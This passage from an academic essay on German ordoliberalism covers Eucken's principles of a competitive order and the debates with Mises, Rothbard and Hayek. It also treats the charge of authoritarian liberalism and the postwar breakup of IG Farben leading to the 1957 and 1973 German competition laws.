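Eucken's fullest account of a competitive order, *Grundsätze der Wirtschaftspolitik* (Principles of Economic Policy), appeared in 1952, two years after his death. It sets out constitutive principles, which establish the order, and regulative principles, which correct faults that remain.

| | Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutive | A working price system | Complete competition, so that prices show what is scarce |
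| | Stable money | No inflation or deflation that distorts prices |
| | Open markets | No barriers to entry, whether the state or private firms set them up |
| | Private property | Private ownership of firms, with competition to check the owners |
| | Freedom of contract | Free agreement, except to restrict competition |
| | Liability | Whoever takes the profits must also bear the losses |
| | Steady policy | Few sudden changes, so that firms can plan and invest |
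| Regulative | Monopoly control | An independent office to supervise monopolies that nobody can remove |
| | Incomes policy | Progressive taxation, within limits that leave investment worthwhile |
| | Correct accounting | Action where firms ignore costs they impose on others, such as ruined forests |
| | Abnormal supply | Measures such as a minimum wage, where falling pay makes people work more and so pushes pay down further |

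Eucken insisted that the constitutive principles work only together. He complained that many countries encouraged concentration through company law while discouraging it through cartel policy. In his account, even liability helps limit private power, because owners who might lose their own money think harder before buying up a competitor.

Complete competition, in the first row, means that every buyer and seller is too small to affect the price and takes it as given. A customer who dislikes one seller can go to another and pay the same, so no seller has power over anyone. Eucken therefore wanted the state to prevent economic power from forming, not just punish its abuse. Abuse is hard to define, and powerful firms can influence the officials who define it. The decree of 1923 banned only abuse, and the record that Kronstein and Leighton describe is what one would expect from Eucken's argument.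 Pettit does not make abuse the test either, but he would accept private power that officials or courts can check, whereas Eucken preferred to prevent it.

### A monopoly that must act as if it had rivals

Some monopolies, such as a town's water network, are unavoidable because building a second one would be mostly wasteful. Eucken wanted the monopoly office to make such firms act as if they faced complete competition. His student Leonhard Miksch, a journalist who later advised Ludwig Erhard on West German economic policy, did much to develop the idea. Goldschmidt and Berndt (2003), in *Leonhard Miksch (1901–1950)*, quote his view that the state must apply "at least part of the rigor" that a free market would have applied.

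A hypothetical railway line, for example, would carry 1,000 passengers a day if travel were free, and 100 fewer for every mark on the fare. Each passenger costs the railway 2 marks, and the track costs 1,000 marks a day even if nobody travels. Under complete competition, the price of a good equals the cost of supplying one more unit, which here is 2 marks.

| | Fare | Passengers a day | Profit a day |
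|---|---|---|---|
| The railway chooses freely | 6.00 marks | 400 | 600 marks |
| The as-if rule | 2.00 marks | 800 | Loss of 1,000 marks |
| The railway breaks even | 3.55 marks | 645 | 0 |

The rule doubles the number of passengers and bankrupts the railway. The state could cover the loss, but the railway would then have every reason to lobby for a larger subsidy. Or the office could allow a fare of 3.55 marks, which would keep the trains running but is not the price the rule prescribes.

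The office also has to find out that carrying a passenger costs 2 marks, and the people who know this work for the railway. If they report 3 marks and the office believes them, the fare becomes 3 marks, 700 people travel, and the railway collects 700 marks a day above the cost of carrying them. Even if the managers were honest, the accounts of the only railway would not show what a rival might have discovered, such as a way to carry a passenger for 1.50 marks or that buses do the job better. Miksch saw part of this difficulty. He held that no reference model stays valid for all time and that officials would have to keep revising theirs as economics advanced.

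The rule also fits badly with Eucken's case against policing conduct, because it leaves the monopoly in place and has officials watch how it behaves. He could reply that it covers only monopolies that nobody can remove, and he hoped that strict supervision would scare other firms into competing. By Pettit's definition, a competent and independent office reduces the railway's domination over its passengers because it can overrule the fare, but the passengers then need a check on the office.

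### Mises, Rothbard and the freedom to form a cartel

In 1949 Eucken quarrelled with the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises over monopoly and what the state should do about it. They were at a meeting of the Mont Pelerin Society, a group of liberal scholars that Friedrich Hayek had first brought together two years before. Vanberg could find only a few lines about the quarrel, written by the economist Wilhelm Röpke. Mises claimed to represent the only true liberalism, Eucken answered back, and Mises eventually made peace. In his books Mises defended an "unhampered market", in which the government protects the market from violence and fraud but does not obstruct it.

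His follower Murray Rothbard applied this to cartels, arguing that producers who agree to make less are using the same freedom as a producer and a customer who agree on a sale. Condemning them, he argued, gives people rights as consumers but denies them the same rights as producers. He saw no difference in principle between a cartel and partners who pool their capital in one company, and he did not object to a cartel whose only aim was to restrict output.

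The Freiburg School replied that even an unhampered market needs courts, and the courts need rules about which promises to enforce. When the Reichsgericht held the pulp maker to his contract, it put state power behind the cartel. Refusing to enforce the contract would have been no more of an intervention than enforcing it. Vanberg adds Hayek's distinction between specific orders, such as fixing a price, and general rules that everyone must follow. A ban on cartels is a general rule, so a liberal can debate whether it is useful but cannot dismiss it as interference. The American economist James Buchanan agreed, and called it a "libertarian blunder" to defend agreements in restraint of trade as if they were ordinary exchanges.

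This reply makes a convincing case against enforcing cartel agreements, but it does not quite justify banning them. Rothbard could accept that courts need not enforce a cartel contract and still deny that the state may punish people who keep one voluntarily. Austria came close to trying this approach. Kronstein and Leighton report that under a law of 1870, its courts generally treated cartel agreements as unenforceable and otherwise left them alone. By 1902 more than fifty cartels of national importance were operating there. They kept members in line through private arbitration and boycotts, and only eight cartel cases reached the highest court between 1878 and 1938. A libertarian can blame tariffs for this, and Eucken's remark about German tariffs gives that view some support. But making the contract unenforceable did little to free a member who feared being boycotted for going to court.

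Rothbard also raises a fair question about consent, since the Saxon pulp makers never agreed to an economic constitution. An ordoliberal can answer that nobody consents to the laws of property and fraud either, and that Rothbard's own market depends on both. But if a general benefit is enough to bind people who never consented, ordoliberals have to show that competition benefits them, including the pulp makers who would go bankrupt in a slump, and the court had sided with the cartel on that point.

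### Hayek and competition as discovery

Later ordoliberals took more from Hayek than from Mises. Hayek shared the Freiburg group's interest in legal rules, but he had long been wary of telling the state which interventions suited a market. Rahtz quotes a 1942 letter in which Hayek told Röpke that he was "not really happy" with how Röpke sorted interventions. Hayek became a professor at Freiburg in 1962, and in a 1968 lecture, "Competition as a Discovery Procedure", he attacked the idea of complete competition.

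Models of complete competition assume that firms already know the cheapest way to make a product and what customers want. Hayek argued that competition is useful because nobody knows these things beforehand. An official who orders a railway to charge the competitive fare cannot know what that fare would be, because no competition has taken place to reveal it. A firm that discovers something new is also its only seller for a while, and the hope of becoming the only seller is one reason firms try to discover things. Hayek therefore objected to the power to keep others from trying to do better, but not to a monopoly that a firm owed to better service.

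Böhm's student Ernst-Joachim Mestmäcker, the first chairman of West Germany's Monopolies Commission, brought this view into competition law. He wanted general rules that would protect each firm's freedom to compete and leave the results open. *Consumer Welfare, Total Welfare and Economic Freedom* (Vanberg 2009) contrasts this goal with the welfare goals that economists have pressed on European competition authorities. Maximising welfare means asking about the effects of each deal, while protecting the freedom to compete favours outright bans on certain kinds of conduct. In his earlier paper, Vanberg argues that complete competition had never fitted the Freiburg approach, because it describes an outcome and the Freiburg writers otherwise judged rules.

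The change made the theory more consistent but gave up part of the case against private power. Eucken would have worried about the invented marketplace that hosts most of the town's sellers, however low its fee. On Hayek's view, an owner who won those sellers with a better service and does nothing to keep rivals out has done nothing wrong, even though expelling a seller would cost her most of her income. Mestmäcker did not follow Hayek fully. He supported merger control, which can stop firms from combining into a dominant one before they have obstructed anybody. Merger control could keep two marketplaces from combining, but it would not help sellers whose only marketplace had grown large by offering a better service.

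## The strong state of 1932 and the charge of authoritarian liberalism

Eucken wanted the state to stop private power from forming, which requires a state that can resist pressure from powerful firms. He and his allies began calling for a stronger state in 1932, the last full year of the Weimar Republic, when more than five million Germans were out of work. Since 1930, chancellors without a majority in the Reichstag, the national parliament, had governed through Article 48 of the constitution, which let the president issue emergency decrees. In 1932 President Paul von Hindenburg signed about sixty of these decrees, while the Reichstag passed five laws. On 20 July the chancellor, Franz von Papen, used a decree to remove the Social Democrat-led government of Prussia, by far the largest German state. Eleven days later the Nazis and Communists together won more than half the seats in the Reichstag.

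### Eucken, Rüstow and Schmitt

In his 1932 essay on the structural transformation of the state, Eucken argued that state and economy had become entangled and that the economy was now dominant. Dathe (2009), in *Walter Euckens Weg zum Liberalismus (1918-1934)*, a defence of Eucken that draws on his letters, points out that by "the economy" he meant heavy industry and big agriculture. Firms that had to compete had little political influence. Eucken thought each new intervention made the state more dependent on the groups that had asked for it. Workers' parties voted for intervention in the hope of better conditions or an end to capitalism, but in his view they ended up supporting the industrialists they attacked.

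His friend Alexander Rüstow knew those industrialists well. Rüstow, an economist, worked for the association of German machine builders, whose members had to buy their steel from cartels. He sent Eucken statistics and reports on how heavy industry influenced newspapers, politicians and even university appointments. In September 1932 he told a meeting of economists in Dresden that liberals needed "a strong state, a state above the economy, above the interest groups" (Hartwich's translation, in *Neoliberalism*, 2009). He considered a state that handed out favours to everybody big but weak, and thought a strong state would do fewer things and be able to refuse. He still wanted it to help people in declining trades move into new ones, instead of protecting the old trades.

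In November the jurist Carl Schmitt used similar words in a speech to 1,500 representatives of heavy industry in the Rhineland and Westphalia. Schmitt, who had defended in court Papen's removal of the Prussian government, distinguished two kinds of "total" state. One is total only in the volume of its activity, because it tries to run the economy and every interest group has a hold on it. The other leaves the economy alone but keeps a firm grip on the army, radio and cinema. Schmitt considered only the second kind strong and cited Italian fascism as proof. He was offering this state to the owners of the steel cartels that Rüstow wanted a strong state to resist.

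### Heller's essay and the later charge

Hermann Heller, a Social Democrat and professor of public law, had been on the other side in the Prussian case. In *Authoritarian Liberalism?* (1933), he asked which parts of life this authoritarian state meant to control, and concluded that it gave up its authority when it came to the economy. Papen wanted to cut social insurance and complained about the cost of elementary schools, but Heller presumed that subsidies to large banks, factories and estates would continue. He called the programme "authoritarian liberalism". He argued that Germans would not put up with it for long under democracy, since by the finance minister's figures nearly 90 per cent of them lived on less than 1,500 marks a year for a family of four.

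Heller also wanted a strong state, one that could resist banks, industry and agriculture. But he thought it could get that strength only by organising the economy to meet the needs of the poorer 90 per cent of the population and so winning their loyalty. He died in exile in Madrid in November 1933.

He never mentioned Eucken or Rüstow. Joerges (2022), in *Authoritarian Liberalism, authoritarian managerialism and the search for alternatives*, calls it a mistake to read the essay as an attack on ordoliberalism, and admits that he once made it himself. Later critics extended the phrase to the ordoliberals, with an argument that runs roughly like this:

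1. When everyone can vote, parties win elections by promising benefits to organised groups.
2. Each benefit draws the state further into the economy and makes it more dependent on those groups, cartels included.
3. So only a state that stands above the groups can keep markets competitive.
4. The groups reach the state through elections and parliament, so the rules of the economy must be out of voters' reach.
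5. Many voters would lose under such rules and would vote them down, so the state has to enforce them without consent.

Eucken and Rüstow openly said that interest groups had captured the state and that it must rise above them. The dispute is about whether they also wanted to put the rules out of voters' reach. That does not necessarily follow, because a reformer could agree with their diagnosis and ask for a different voting system, or for courts that strike down privileges.

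The critics have some good evidence. In letters to Rüstow around 1930, Eucken wrote that democracies had no sense of systematic policy and threw scraps to their supporters and to dangerous opponents. Dathe, who is sympathetic to Eucken, concludes that he favoured rule by able elites with only weak ties to the voters. In 1929 Rüstow proposed a temporary dictatorship to overcome the splintering of German politics. In his 1933 book, Böhm defined the economic constitution by analogy with Schmitt's definition of a state's constitution as a fundamental decision. Joerges finds the passage incriminating, though he also quotes the legal scholar Guillaume Grégoire, who thinks Böhm was turning Schmitt's concept against him.

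Eucken's list of the groups to be resisted is also a problem. In February 1930 he told Rüstow that German social policy was "madness". His example was Bata, the Czech shoemaker. He thought its cheap shoes should have moved German workers from shoemaking into artificial silk, but that unemployment insurance kept them waiting in their old trade. He was thus objecting to both tariffs and unemployment benefits because he thought they stopped the economy from adjusting.

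But an unemployed shoemaker who draws benefits has no power over others like the power a steel cartel has over the machine builders who need its steel. On Pettit's view the benefit even protects him, because it lets him refuse a bad employer. Eucken could answer that high wages, which he blamed on unions and state arbitration, had priced people out of work. That claim about the labour market, however, gives no reason to treat the workers as one more group holding the state captive.

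### From Schmitt to the euro

Bonefeld (2017), in *Authoritarian Liberalism*, traces a line from Schmitt through the ordoliberals to the euro. He argues that the ordoliberals agreed with Schmitt that the state dominates its relationship with the market, and that a free economy therefore depends on a strong state. Streeck (2015), in *Heller, Schmitt and the Euro*, describes such a state as weak towards the capitalist economy but strong in resisting democratic interference with it. In a 2021 book on the transformation of modern Europe, the legal scholar Michael Wilkinson argues that ordoliberal ideas spread from West Germany into the European Community, shaped the 1992 Maastricht Treaty that created the currency union, and guided Europe's response to the debt crisis after 2009.

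The euro crisis gave these writers a vivid example. The treaty limits government deficits and debt, and changing it requires every member state to agree. Governments that could no longer borrow received emergency loans on condition that they cut spending and wages. In July 2015 Greek voters rejected the creditors' terms by 61 per cent to 39, and eight days later their government accepted terms that were at least as harsh. Somek's *Authoritarian Liberalism* (2015) applies Heller's phrase to how the monetary union is governed, and Scheuerman's *Hermann Heller and the European Crisis* (2015) tentatively supports him.

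It is less clear how much of this the ordoliberals caused. Joerges notes that the Bundesbank and hundreds of German economics professors criticised the common currency before it began. He also cites the political scientist Philip Manow, who found that French and Italian leaders had counted on binding European rules, partly to restrain wages at home. Eucken's principle of liability would have made the banks that lent to Greece bear their losses. Joerges still thinks that every version of the economic constitution lets economic doctrine rule without democratic legitimacy.

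The euro's rules also barely address private power, since they limit government borrowing and leave cartels to other parts of the law. In Joerges's account, the generation of Böhm's student Mestmäcker shifted ordoliberalism's main target from private economic power to public regulation that distorts competition. If he is right, the method of binding the state by rules outlasted much of Eucken and Böhm's purpose for it.

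### What the Freiburg members did and wrote

Defenders reply that by a strong state the ordoliberals meant one independent of lobbies and bound by law. Köhler and Nientiedt (2021), in *Was Walter Eucken a proponent of authoritarian liberalism?*, find that Eucken and Schmitt described the entanglement of state and economy in similar terms but proposed different remedies. In their view, Eucken's complaints about democracy concern two problems that everyone recognises, lobbying and the tyranny of the majority. Unlike Rüstow, he did not propose a dictatorship. He welcomed the efforts of Hans Luther, a former chancellor who wanted to abolish proportional representation so that parliament would produce clear majorities. That idea also had supporters on the left. In a second essay of 1932 Eucken attacked the "total state" and the belief that the state could give people's lives a meaning. The purpose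 of political liberalism, he wrote, was to widen each person's private sphere and protect it from the state.

Germany soon got a strong, authoritarian state, but it did not bring competition, and within six months it had passed the compulsory cartel law. Its rule tested what the Freiburg members had meant by a strong state.

Eucken refused to cooperate with the Nazis from the start. His family ran a society devoted to the philosophy of his father, Rudolf Eucken, and when leading members wanted to bring it closer to the Nazis in 1933, he dictated the letters of refusal. In 1937 Böhm criticised the persecution of the Jews at a dinner in Jena, where he was teaching, and a Nazi colleague denounced him. The authorities barred him from teaching, and he did not return to a university post until 1945. After the pogrom of 9 November 1938, Böhm, Eucken and a group of Protestant scholars in Freiburg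 began meeting to discuss whether Christians might resist the state. At the request of the theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer, members wrote a secret memorandum in 1942 and 1943 on how to order Germany after the war. After the attempt on Hitler's life in July 1944, the Gestapo arrested three members and interrogated Eucken. Rüstow and Wilhelm Röpke had left the country in 1933.

The ordoliberals also made compromises. Eucken and Böhm both wrote for a 1942 volume published by the Academy for German Law, a Nazi body, and Böhm's chapter presented competition as a way for the state to steer the economy. Alfred Müller-Armack, who later coined the term "social market economy" and whom Rahtz counts among the five founders of ordoliberalism, joined the Nazi party in 1933 and wrote in its favour. One appendix to the secret memorandum condemned the murder of the Jews but proposed that those who survived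 should have the legal status of foreigners wherever they lived. This plainly contradicted Böhm's idea of a private-law society, in which everyone has the same legal status.

Joerges says the group's members were "not democrats" but opposed the regime, and the record supports both claims. Their conduct is strong evidence against the claim that they wanted a dictatorship like the one Schmitt recommended. It does not show that they trusted voters, because many conservatives opposed Hitler without trusting voters.

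Eucken's later writing is better evidence against the charge of authoritarianism. In his *Principles of Economic Policy* he argued that the constitutional state of the nineteenth century had protected citizens against officials but not against private power, and that they needed protection from both. He opposed nationalising monopolies because that would put economic and political power in the same hands. Nientiedt and Köhler (2016), in *Liberalism and democracy*, conclude that he objected to the way democracy worked in practice and not to the ideal. Yet in their 2021 paper they concede that he was less explicit about whether people should be able to choose the rules they live under. In 1947 Böhm called the free market the most perfect expression of mass democracy, with prices as a continuous vote. The comparison is odd, since rich people have more votes in a market than poor people do.

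The Federal Republic did not give the ordoliberals' rules the protection the critics describe. In 1954 and again in 1979, the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the theory that the German constitution contained an economic constitution, so elected majorities could still choose from a wide range of economic policies.

### Can the people check a strong state?

A state that can break up a steel trust could ruin almost anyone else, even if it is law-abiding. Pettit's theory therefore needs two layers of protection. The state protects people from one another through law and social policy, and the citizens together protect each person from the state by voting, protesting, disobeying and, as a last resort, rebelling.

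Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that this arrangement defeats itself. A people with enough power to resist its government also has enough power to overpower any one of its members. The people may not wish to do so, but Pettit insists that nobody becomes free through the goodwill of others. So each citizen is dominated either by the state or by the people.

Simpson argues from a case with three masters and a slave. No master is strong enough to overpower the slave alone, but any two could do it together. One wants to, but the other two refuse. The slave is plainly dominated, because he depends on each of those two not changing her mind. If the hostile master becomes kind as well, the slave is safer, but he would still be prudent to flatter all three, and Pettit takes the need to flatter as a sign that someone is not free. Simpson compares the slave to a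 Dalit, a member of the lowest group in the Indian caste system, who draws water from a village well where upper-caste people once attacked Dalits for doing so. If every villager has sincerely given up caste, he can drink in peace, but only their convictions protect him.

The case also applies to a labor market where, instead of masters, three employers could jointly blacklist a worker, though none could do it alone. If Simpson is right, competition never frees her, even when the employers are not considering acting together.

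Pettit could reply that domination is always a relation between two wills. The philosopher Niko Kolodny has suggested testing whether interference follows when one party's will changes and everyone else's stays fixed. If a slave has three kind masters, changing one master's will does not lead to interference, so nobody dominates the slave. Banning cartels then makes good sense, because the danger begins when the employers agree. But the test causes a problem when applied to the state, since a single citizen who decides to resist cannot stop a government either. If scattered citizens have power over the state before they organise, it is hard to see why they lack it over their neighbour.

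Pettit's better answer concerns institutions. In Mantzavinos's dialogue, Pettit and the student agree that republican freedom needs constantly vigilant citizens and a mixed constitution, in which no single body controls lawmaking and the other functions of government. Under such a constitution, the people cannot readily act as one against a person they dislike. A hostile majority has to get a law through the legislature, officials have to apply it and judges have to uphold it, and the person can contest it at each stage. An employer who wants to fire a worker at will faces none of these obstacles.

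Simpson can answer that legislators and judges are people too, and that nothing would stop them if they all turned against someone together. He concludes that freedom ultimately depends on civic virtue, as older republicans believed. He seems right that no constitution can do without it. But if the mere possibility of everyone turning against someone makes that person unfree, a citizen with rights and a slave with a kind master are both simply unfree, and a theory of freedom ought to distinguish them. Pettit can do so by treating domination as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people would have to turn against someone and the obstacles they would face. However, counting the obstacles to a conspiracy comes close to estimating how likely it is, which is the measure Carter and Kramer proposed.

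How authoritarian a strong state is depends largely on which parts of it voters cannot change. A monopoly office can be independent of lobbies and still be under citizens' control if ministers cannot give it orders in particular cases but firms can appeal its rulings and parliament can rewrite its statute. Greek voters have no comparable control over a treaty that can be changed only if every member state agrees. Eucken and Rüstow did not say in 1932 which of these arrangements they had in mind.

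## Breaking up IG Farben and writing the German competition act of 1957

In 1945 four foreign armies took over the government of Germany, and German industry could not capture it. The Americans brought with them a theory that linked fascism to private economic power. President Franklin Roosevelt had told Congress in 1938 that fascism was, in essence, the growth of private power until it became stronger than the democratic state. Senator Harley Kilgore, who held hearings on German cartels during the war, later wrote that their money and influence had made it possible for the Nazis to seize power. At Potsdam in August 1945 the Allies agreed to decentralise the German economy to end its "excessive concentration of economic power", naming cartels, syndicates and trusts as the main examples.

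### Did concentrated industry help Hitler?

Later historians have rejected much of Kilgore's account. Henry Turner found that in the last years of the Weimar Republic big business gave most of its political money to the Nazis' conservative opponents. Hitler had more support among small businessmen, who felt trapped between the cartels and the unions. The large donations came after he became chancellor on 30 January 1933. Three weeks later he met several dozen industrialists, and his ally Hjalmar Schacht collected three million marks from them.

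Crane (2023), in *De-Nazifying by De-Cartelizing*, accepts most of this but argues that the structure of German industry helped Hitler whatever the industrialists wanted. In early 1933 the Nazis held only three of eleven cabinet posts and did not yet control the army. A few giant firms could offer the regime money and organisation in return for protected profits, a bargain that hundreds of small competitors could hardly have struck or enforced. Those firms could also impose Nazi policy on whole workforces, as Krupp did from August 1933 by dismissing workers who refused to give the Nazi salute. Market-sharing agreements between German and American firms let the regime hold back American production of war materials such as synthetic rubber. Power also became more concentrated inside the firms, and in 1943 a decree from Hitler put Krupp entirely in the family's hands.

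Crane's best evidence is that the compulsory cartel law of July 1933 and a decree of 1936 turned the cartels into branches of the state's economic administration, with registers of their members. Many of these cartels consisted of small and medium-sized firms, so the danger here came more from collusion than from size. Crane grants that the Nazis might have built such a system from nothing, but thinks it would have taken them longer.

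Much of his material comes from American investigators who were hoping to break up the firms they described, and the historian Gerald Feldman has warned against relying on their judgments. His material also comes from one country. *Resistance of the Defeated* (Segreto and Wubs, 2014) cites a 1943 State Department count of international cartels, which found French firms in 67, German firms in 57 and British firms in 53. Britain did not become a dictatorship, and France did so only after a military defeat. International cartels are an imperfect measure of how concentrated a country's own industry is, but the count makes it unlikely that cartels alone cause fascism.

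The narrower claim that a dictator can easily take over private concentrations of power holds up better. It supports the republican view that a powerful party's present intentions are poor protection, since few cartel managers of the 1920s meant to serve a dictator. But someone who thinks that only the state threatens freedom could accept it too, because on this account the cartels did their worst damage as tools of the state.

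### A law against size

The American military government set up a Decartelization Branch in December 1945. One of its papers described German industry as "economic empire and private business government". On 12 February 1947 the American and British authorities issued nearly identical laws, Law No. 56 and Ordinance No. 78, which banned cartels and allowed the occupiers to dissolve or divide excessive concentrations. They were to examine any company with more than 10,000 employees as a presumed excessive concentration. A firm could therefore come under suspicion without having raised a price or obstructed a rival. This was closer to a rule against power itself than anything in the Sherman Act.

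The Branch listed 69 combines for further investigation and in June 1947 chose six to begin with, including Siemens & Halske and Bosch. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, then stopped most of the work. He refused to break up Henschel, a locomotive maker, while German transport was close to a standstill. He told the Branch's chief that the aim was "getting Germany on her feet and off the back of the American taxpayer". In 1948 members of the Branch protested to President Truman that its staff had fallen from 150 to about 50 in eighteen months and was about to be cut in half.

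James Martin, who had resigned as the Branch's chief in 1947, blamed American corporations that wanted to protect their German business partners. Many of Clay's economic officials did come from large American firms. John Stedman, the secretary of an official review in 1949, gave a broader explanation: officials had never agreed whether they were punishing Germany, disarming it, building it up against the Soviet Union or making it democratic. The British and French gave little support, and nobody had explained the policy to the Germans. Clay's reasons also made sense from his point of view, since smaller firms would take years to bring benefits and the shortages were immediate. The outbreak of war in Korea in 1950 made West German industry even more valuable.

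The Germans had no vote on any of this, so the occupiers' power over German firms was arbitrary by Pettit's definition, however good its purpose. Crane adds that a military government is centralised and hierarchical, and suggests that Clay's officials preferred concentrated firms partly for that reason.

### From one IG Farben to three large firms

IG Farben, formed in 1925 when the leading German chemical companies merged, employed about 120,000 people and dominated markets such as synthetic fuel. The Allies seized it under a special law in November 1945. Crane credits the Decartelization Branch with breaking it up in 1945, but Segreto and Wubs report that other officials handled the case and that the company was not legally divided until the early 1950s.

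*Sovereignty Trade-Offs between Politics and the Economy* (Müller 2022) describes how the Americans planned the breakup of IG Farben. They wanted a German state free of influence from big business, and in 1948 their plans implied about 75 successor companies (some historians say 50). Fearing that German politicians would interfere, they barred official contact between German government bodies and the panel that was to plan the division. They filled the panel with businessmen. Its chairman, Hermann Bücher, had run the electrical company AEG and been a close friend of IG Farben's founding chairman. In 1927 he had written that hindering cartels would impede progress.

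Bücher privately passed information to the head of the German economic administration, whose office was about 200 yards from the panel's. The panel told the Allies that it needed more data before it could judge their lists. It then looked for the largest plant that could not be divided, instead of asking how small each company could be. It settled on Leverkusen and sized the other companies to match. When several plants asked to become independent, Bücher and a colleague questioned them about research costs and patents. The French agreed to oppose further American demands in return for minority shareholdings.

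The breakup produced Bayer, Hoechst and BASF, along with some smaller companies. Müller reports that the three tacitly divided up their products and that their boards stayed in touch. Joseph Borkin, who had investigated IG Farben for the US Justice Department, wrote in the late 1970s that each had grown larger than IG Farben was at its peak. The breakup did replace one board with three, so a chemist or supplier could leave one company for another. But although the Americans had wanted to keep business from governing, they left the decision to businessmen whom voters could not remove.

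### Josten's draft and Erhard's bills

Meanwhile, German officials were writing their own law. A June 1948 statute had already declared that monopolies should be abolished and, until then, supervised by the state. Ludwig Erhard, who directed economic policy in the American and British zones and became West Germany's first economics minister, received a full draft of the new law in July 1949. Its main author was Paul Josten, who had headed the cartel section of the old Economics Ministry. Müller traces important parts of the draft to Böhm and Rüstow.

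The draft would have

- banned all cartels, with exceptions only by permission of a monopoly office;
- allowed the office to break up powerful firms, including single companies that belonged to no cartel;
- let the office control the prices of the firms that remained powerful and make them supply customers;
- made the office independent and backed it with severe penalties.

This was close to Eucken's programme, and it raised the old question of who would check the strong state. The *Schriftlicher Bericht des Ausschusses für Wirtschaftspolitik*, the 1957 report of the Bundestag's economic committee, criticised the office's powers as unlimited. The draft also ran into a legal obstacle. In March 1949 the Allies had asked the Germans for a law against cartels but had kept for themselves the power to break up firms, just as Clay was giving up deconcentration.

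American pressure made the German drafts stricter on cartels. In 1949 the official Eberhard Günther wrote a second draft that banned only "substantial" restrictions of competition, which in practice would have meant letting cartels operate and policing their abuses. According to the committee's report, the Americans would not accept it. Later drafts returned to a general ban with listed exceptions, and Erhard's ministry defended its version against an Allied counter-draft.

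Erhard's bill reached parliament in June 1952. He argued that the state had to establish competition as a principle, not merely correct abuses, and said the freedom to suppress freedom had no place in a free market. He promised that lower costs would reach consumers. The Federation of German Industry wanted to keep cartels legal. Its leader, Fritz Berg, belonged to a small circle of businessmen who advised Chancellor Konrad Adenauer outside the ministries. A minister from North Rhine-Westphalia, home of the Ruhr, objected that no other European country had adopted an American-style ban and that some cartels were useful.

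Parliament ran out of time to pass the bill in 1953, and the government submitted it again the next year. In March 1955 it was up against two rival bills. Hermann Höcherl and other members proposed to allow most cartels unless they did harm. Böhm, by then a member of parliament, proposed a stricter ban, with narrower exceptions and a power to forbid mergers that would create a dominant firm. The committee held 86 meetings on the three bills.

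Some lawyers argued that the new constitution protected freedom of contract and therefore cartels, as the Reichsgericht had more or less assumed in 1897. Kurt Biedenkopf, then a young legal scholar, replied that freedom of contract itself requires an order in which individuals are "protected against unlicensed interference from private powers". That is close to the definition of freedom Pettit published forty years later. In its report, the committee favoured competition because it was economically useful, and separately considered concentrated private power undesirable because it endangered a free society and state. This is better evidence for Deutscher's thesis than most antitrust debates offer, although principles are easy for a committee to state, and the clauses that followed were less firm.

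### What the law of 27 July 1957 allowed

The Act against Restraints of Competition took effect on 1 January 1958. Section 1 made agreements between firms ineffective if they were likely to influence the market by restricting competition. Firms that acted on such an agreement risked a fine. A new Federal Cartel Office in Berlin enforced the Act under the economics minister's general supervision, and firms could appeal its decisions to the courts.

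The Act allowed many exceptions. Cartels could agree on uniform terms of sale or on discounts if the Cartel Office did not object within three months. The Office could license other cartels to adapt to a slump, rationalise production or regulate imports, while cartels that affected only exports just had to register. In an emergency the minister could license any cartel. Agriculture, banking, insurance, transport and energy were largely exempt, and the Act did not cover labour relations. Makers of branded goods could fix the prices shops charged, and by the end of 1970 they were doing so for 171,766 items.

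| Provision | Where it mainly came from |
|---|---|
| Cartel agreements have no legal effect | Böhm's argument that contracts may not abolish competition, with American insistence on a ban |
| Licences for particular kinds of cartel | Concession to the industry federation |
| Supervision of dominant firms for abuse | Eucken's monopoly office, much weakened; also a concession to the Social Democrats |
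| Fixed retail prices for branded goods | Concession that protected manufacturers and small shops |
| Large mergers reported, but not subject to approval | Concession to firms that wanted to grow; the government had proposed approval |
| No power to break up firms | Dropped after Josten's draft, when the Allies had reserved that power |

The attribution of the licences and the abuse rules comes from *Anti-Trust Law in West Germany*, a 1974 survey by Heil and Vorbrugg, and is too neat in places. The abuse rules suited the Social Democrats, who distrusted large private firms, but Eucken had wanted supervision for monopolies that nobody could remove. The committee gave the same reason for supervising gas, water and rail networks. It extended the rules to markets with a few large sellers, where firms may keep prices in step without an agreement because each fears starting a price war.

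In *"Cartels" Under the New German Cartel Statute*, Kronstein (1958) judged that the ban rested on the same principle as the Sherman Act but worried about how it would work. One of his examples was a cartel of pottery producers that the Economics Ministry had licensed in May 1957. It covered 70 per cent of the producers, who sold through a joint agency and owed a penalty of three times the price for anything they sold elsewhere. The agency could raise prices only if producers with 75 per cent of sales wanted it to, but the wishes of producers with 25 per cent were enough for a cut. The ministry reasoned that central selling saved transport and guaranteed a full range of goods, and it required the agency to supply all customers on the same terms.

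Apart from the state's conditions, this is much like the arrangement the Saxon pulp makers had in 1897, except that the producers now needed permission, which an official could refuse or revoke. Kronstein also noticed that German lawyers used "ineffective" for contracts that become binding retroactively once an authority approves them. A member who broke the agreement while a licence was pending might later have to pay damages, so he would probably obey in the meantime. Kronstein urged the courts to reject that reading.

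A dominant firm could keep its position as long as it did not abuse it, and it could buy its rivals if it reported the purchases. The economic committee had rejected a requirement that mergers be approved because it thought German firms still needed to merge to become efficient. The law therefore restricted agreements among ten small producers but left them free to merge into one large producer. Eucken had criticized this kind of inconsistency.

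### Merger control in 1973

In 1967 the Cartel Office fined Bayer, BASF, Hoechst and Cassella, all successors of IG Farben, for raising the price of aniline dyes together. The Federal Supreme Court cleared them in December 1970 because the Act covered only agreements meant to be legally binding, and the firms had raised prices together without one. The European Commission had meanwhile fined the same firms under the European treaty, which also banned "concerted practices".

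An amendment of 3 August 1973 closed that gap and ended price fixing for branded goods other than publications. More importantly, it required the Cartel Office to prohibit mergers that would create or strengthen a dominant position, unless the firms could show that improvements to competition outweighed the harm. The law now presumed a firm dominant if it held a third of a market and had annual sales above 250 million marks. The government explained that the concentration of firms had replaced cartels as its main problem.

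The minister of economics could still approve a prohibited merger for the sake of the wider economy or a paramount public interest. The government soon needed this exception for its own plan to combine two oil companies, Veba and Gelsenberg, into a national champion. The Cartel Office prohibited the merger on 8 January 1974, and the minister approved it within weeks. The office had shown that it could oppose its own government, though its opposition might have little effect. Still, the minister had to overrule it in public and give reasons, which Adenauer's circle of advisers had never had to do.

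### How German is European competition law?

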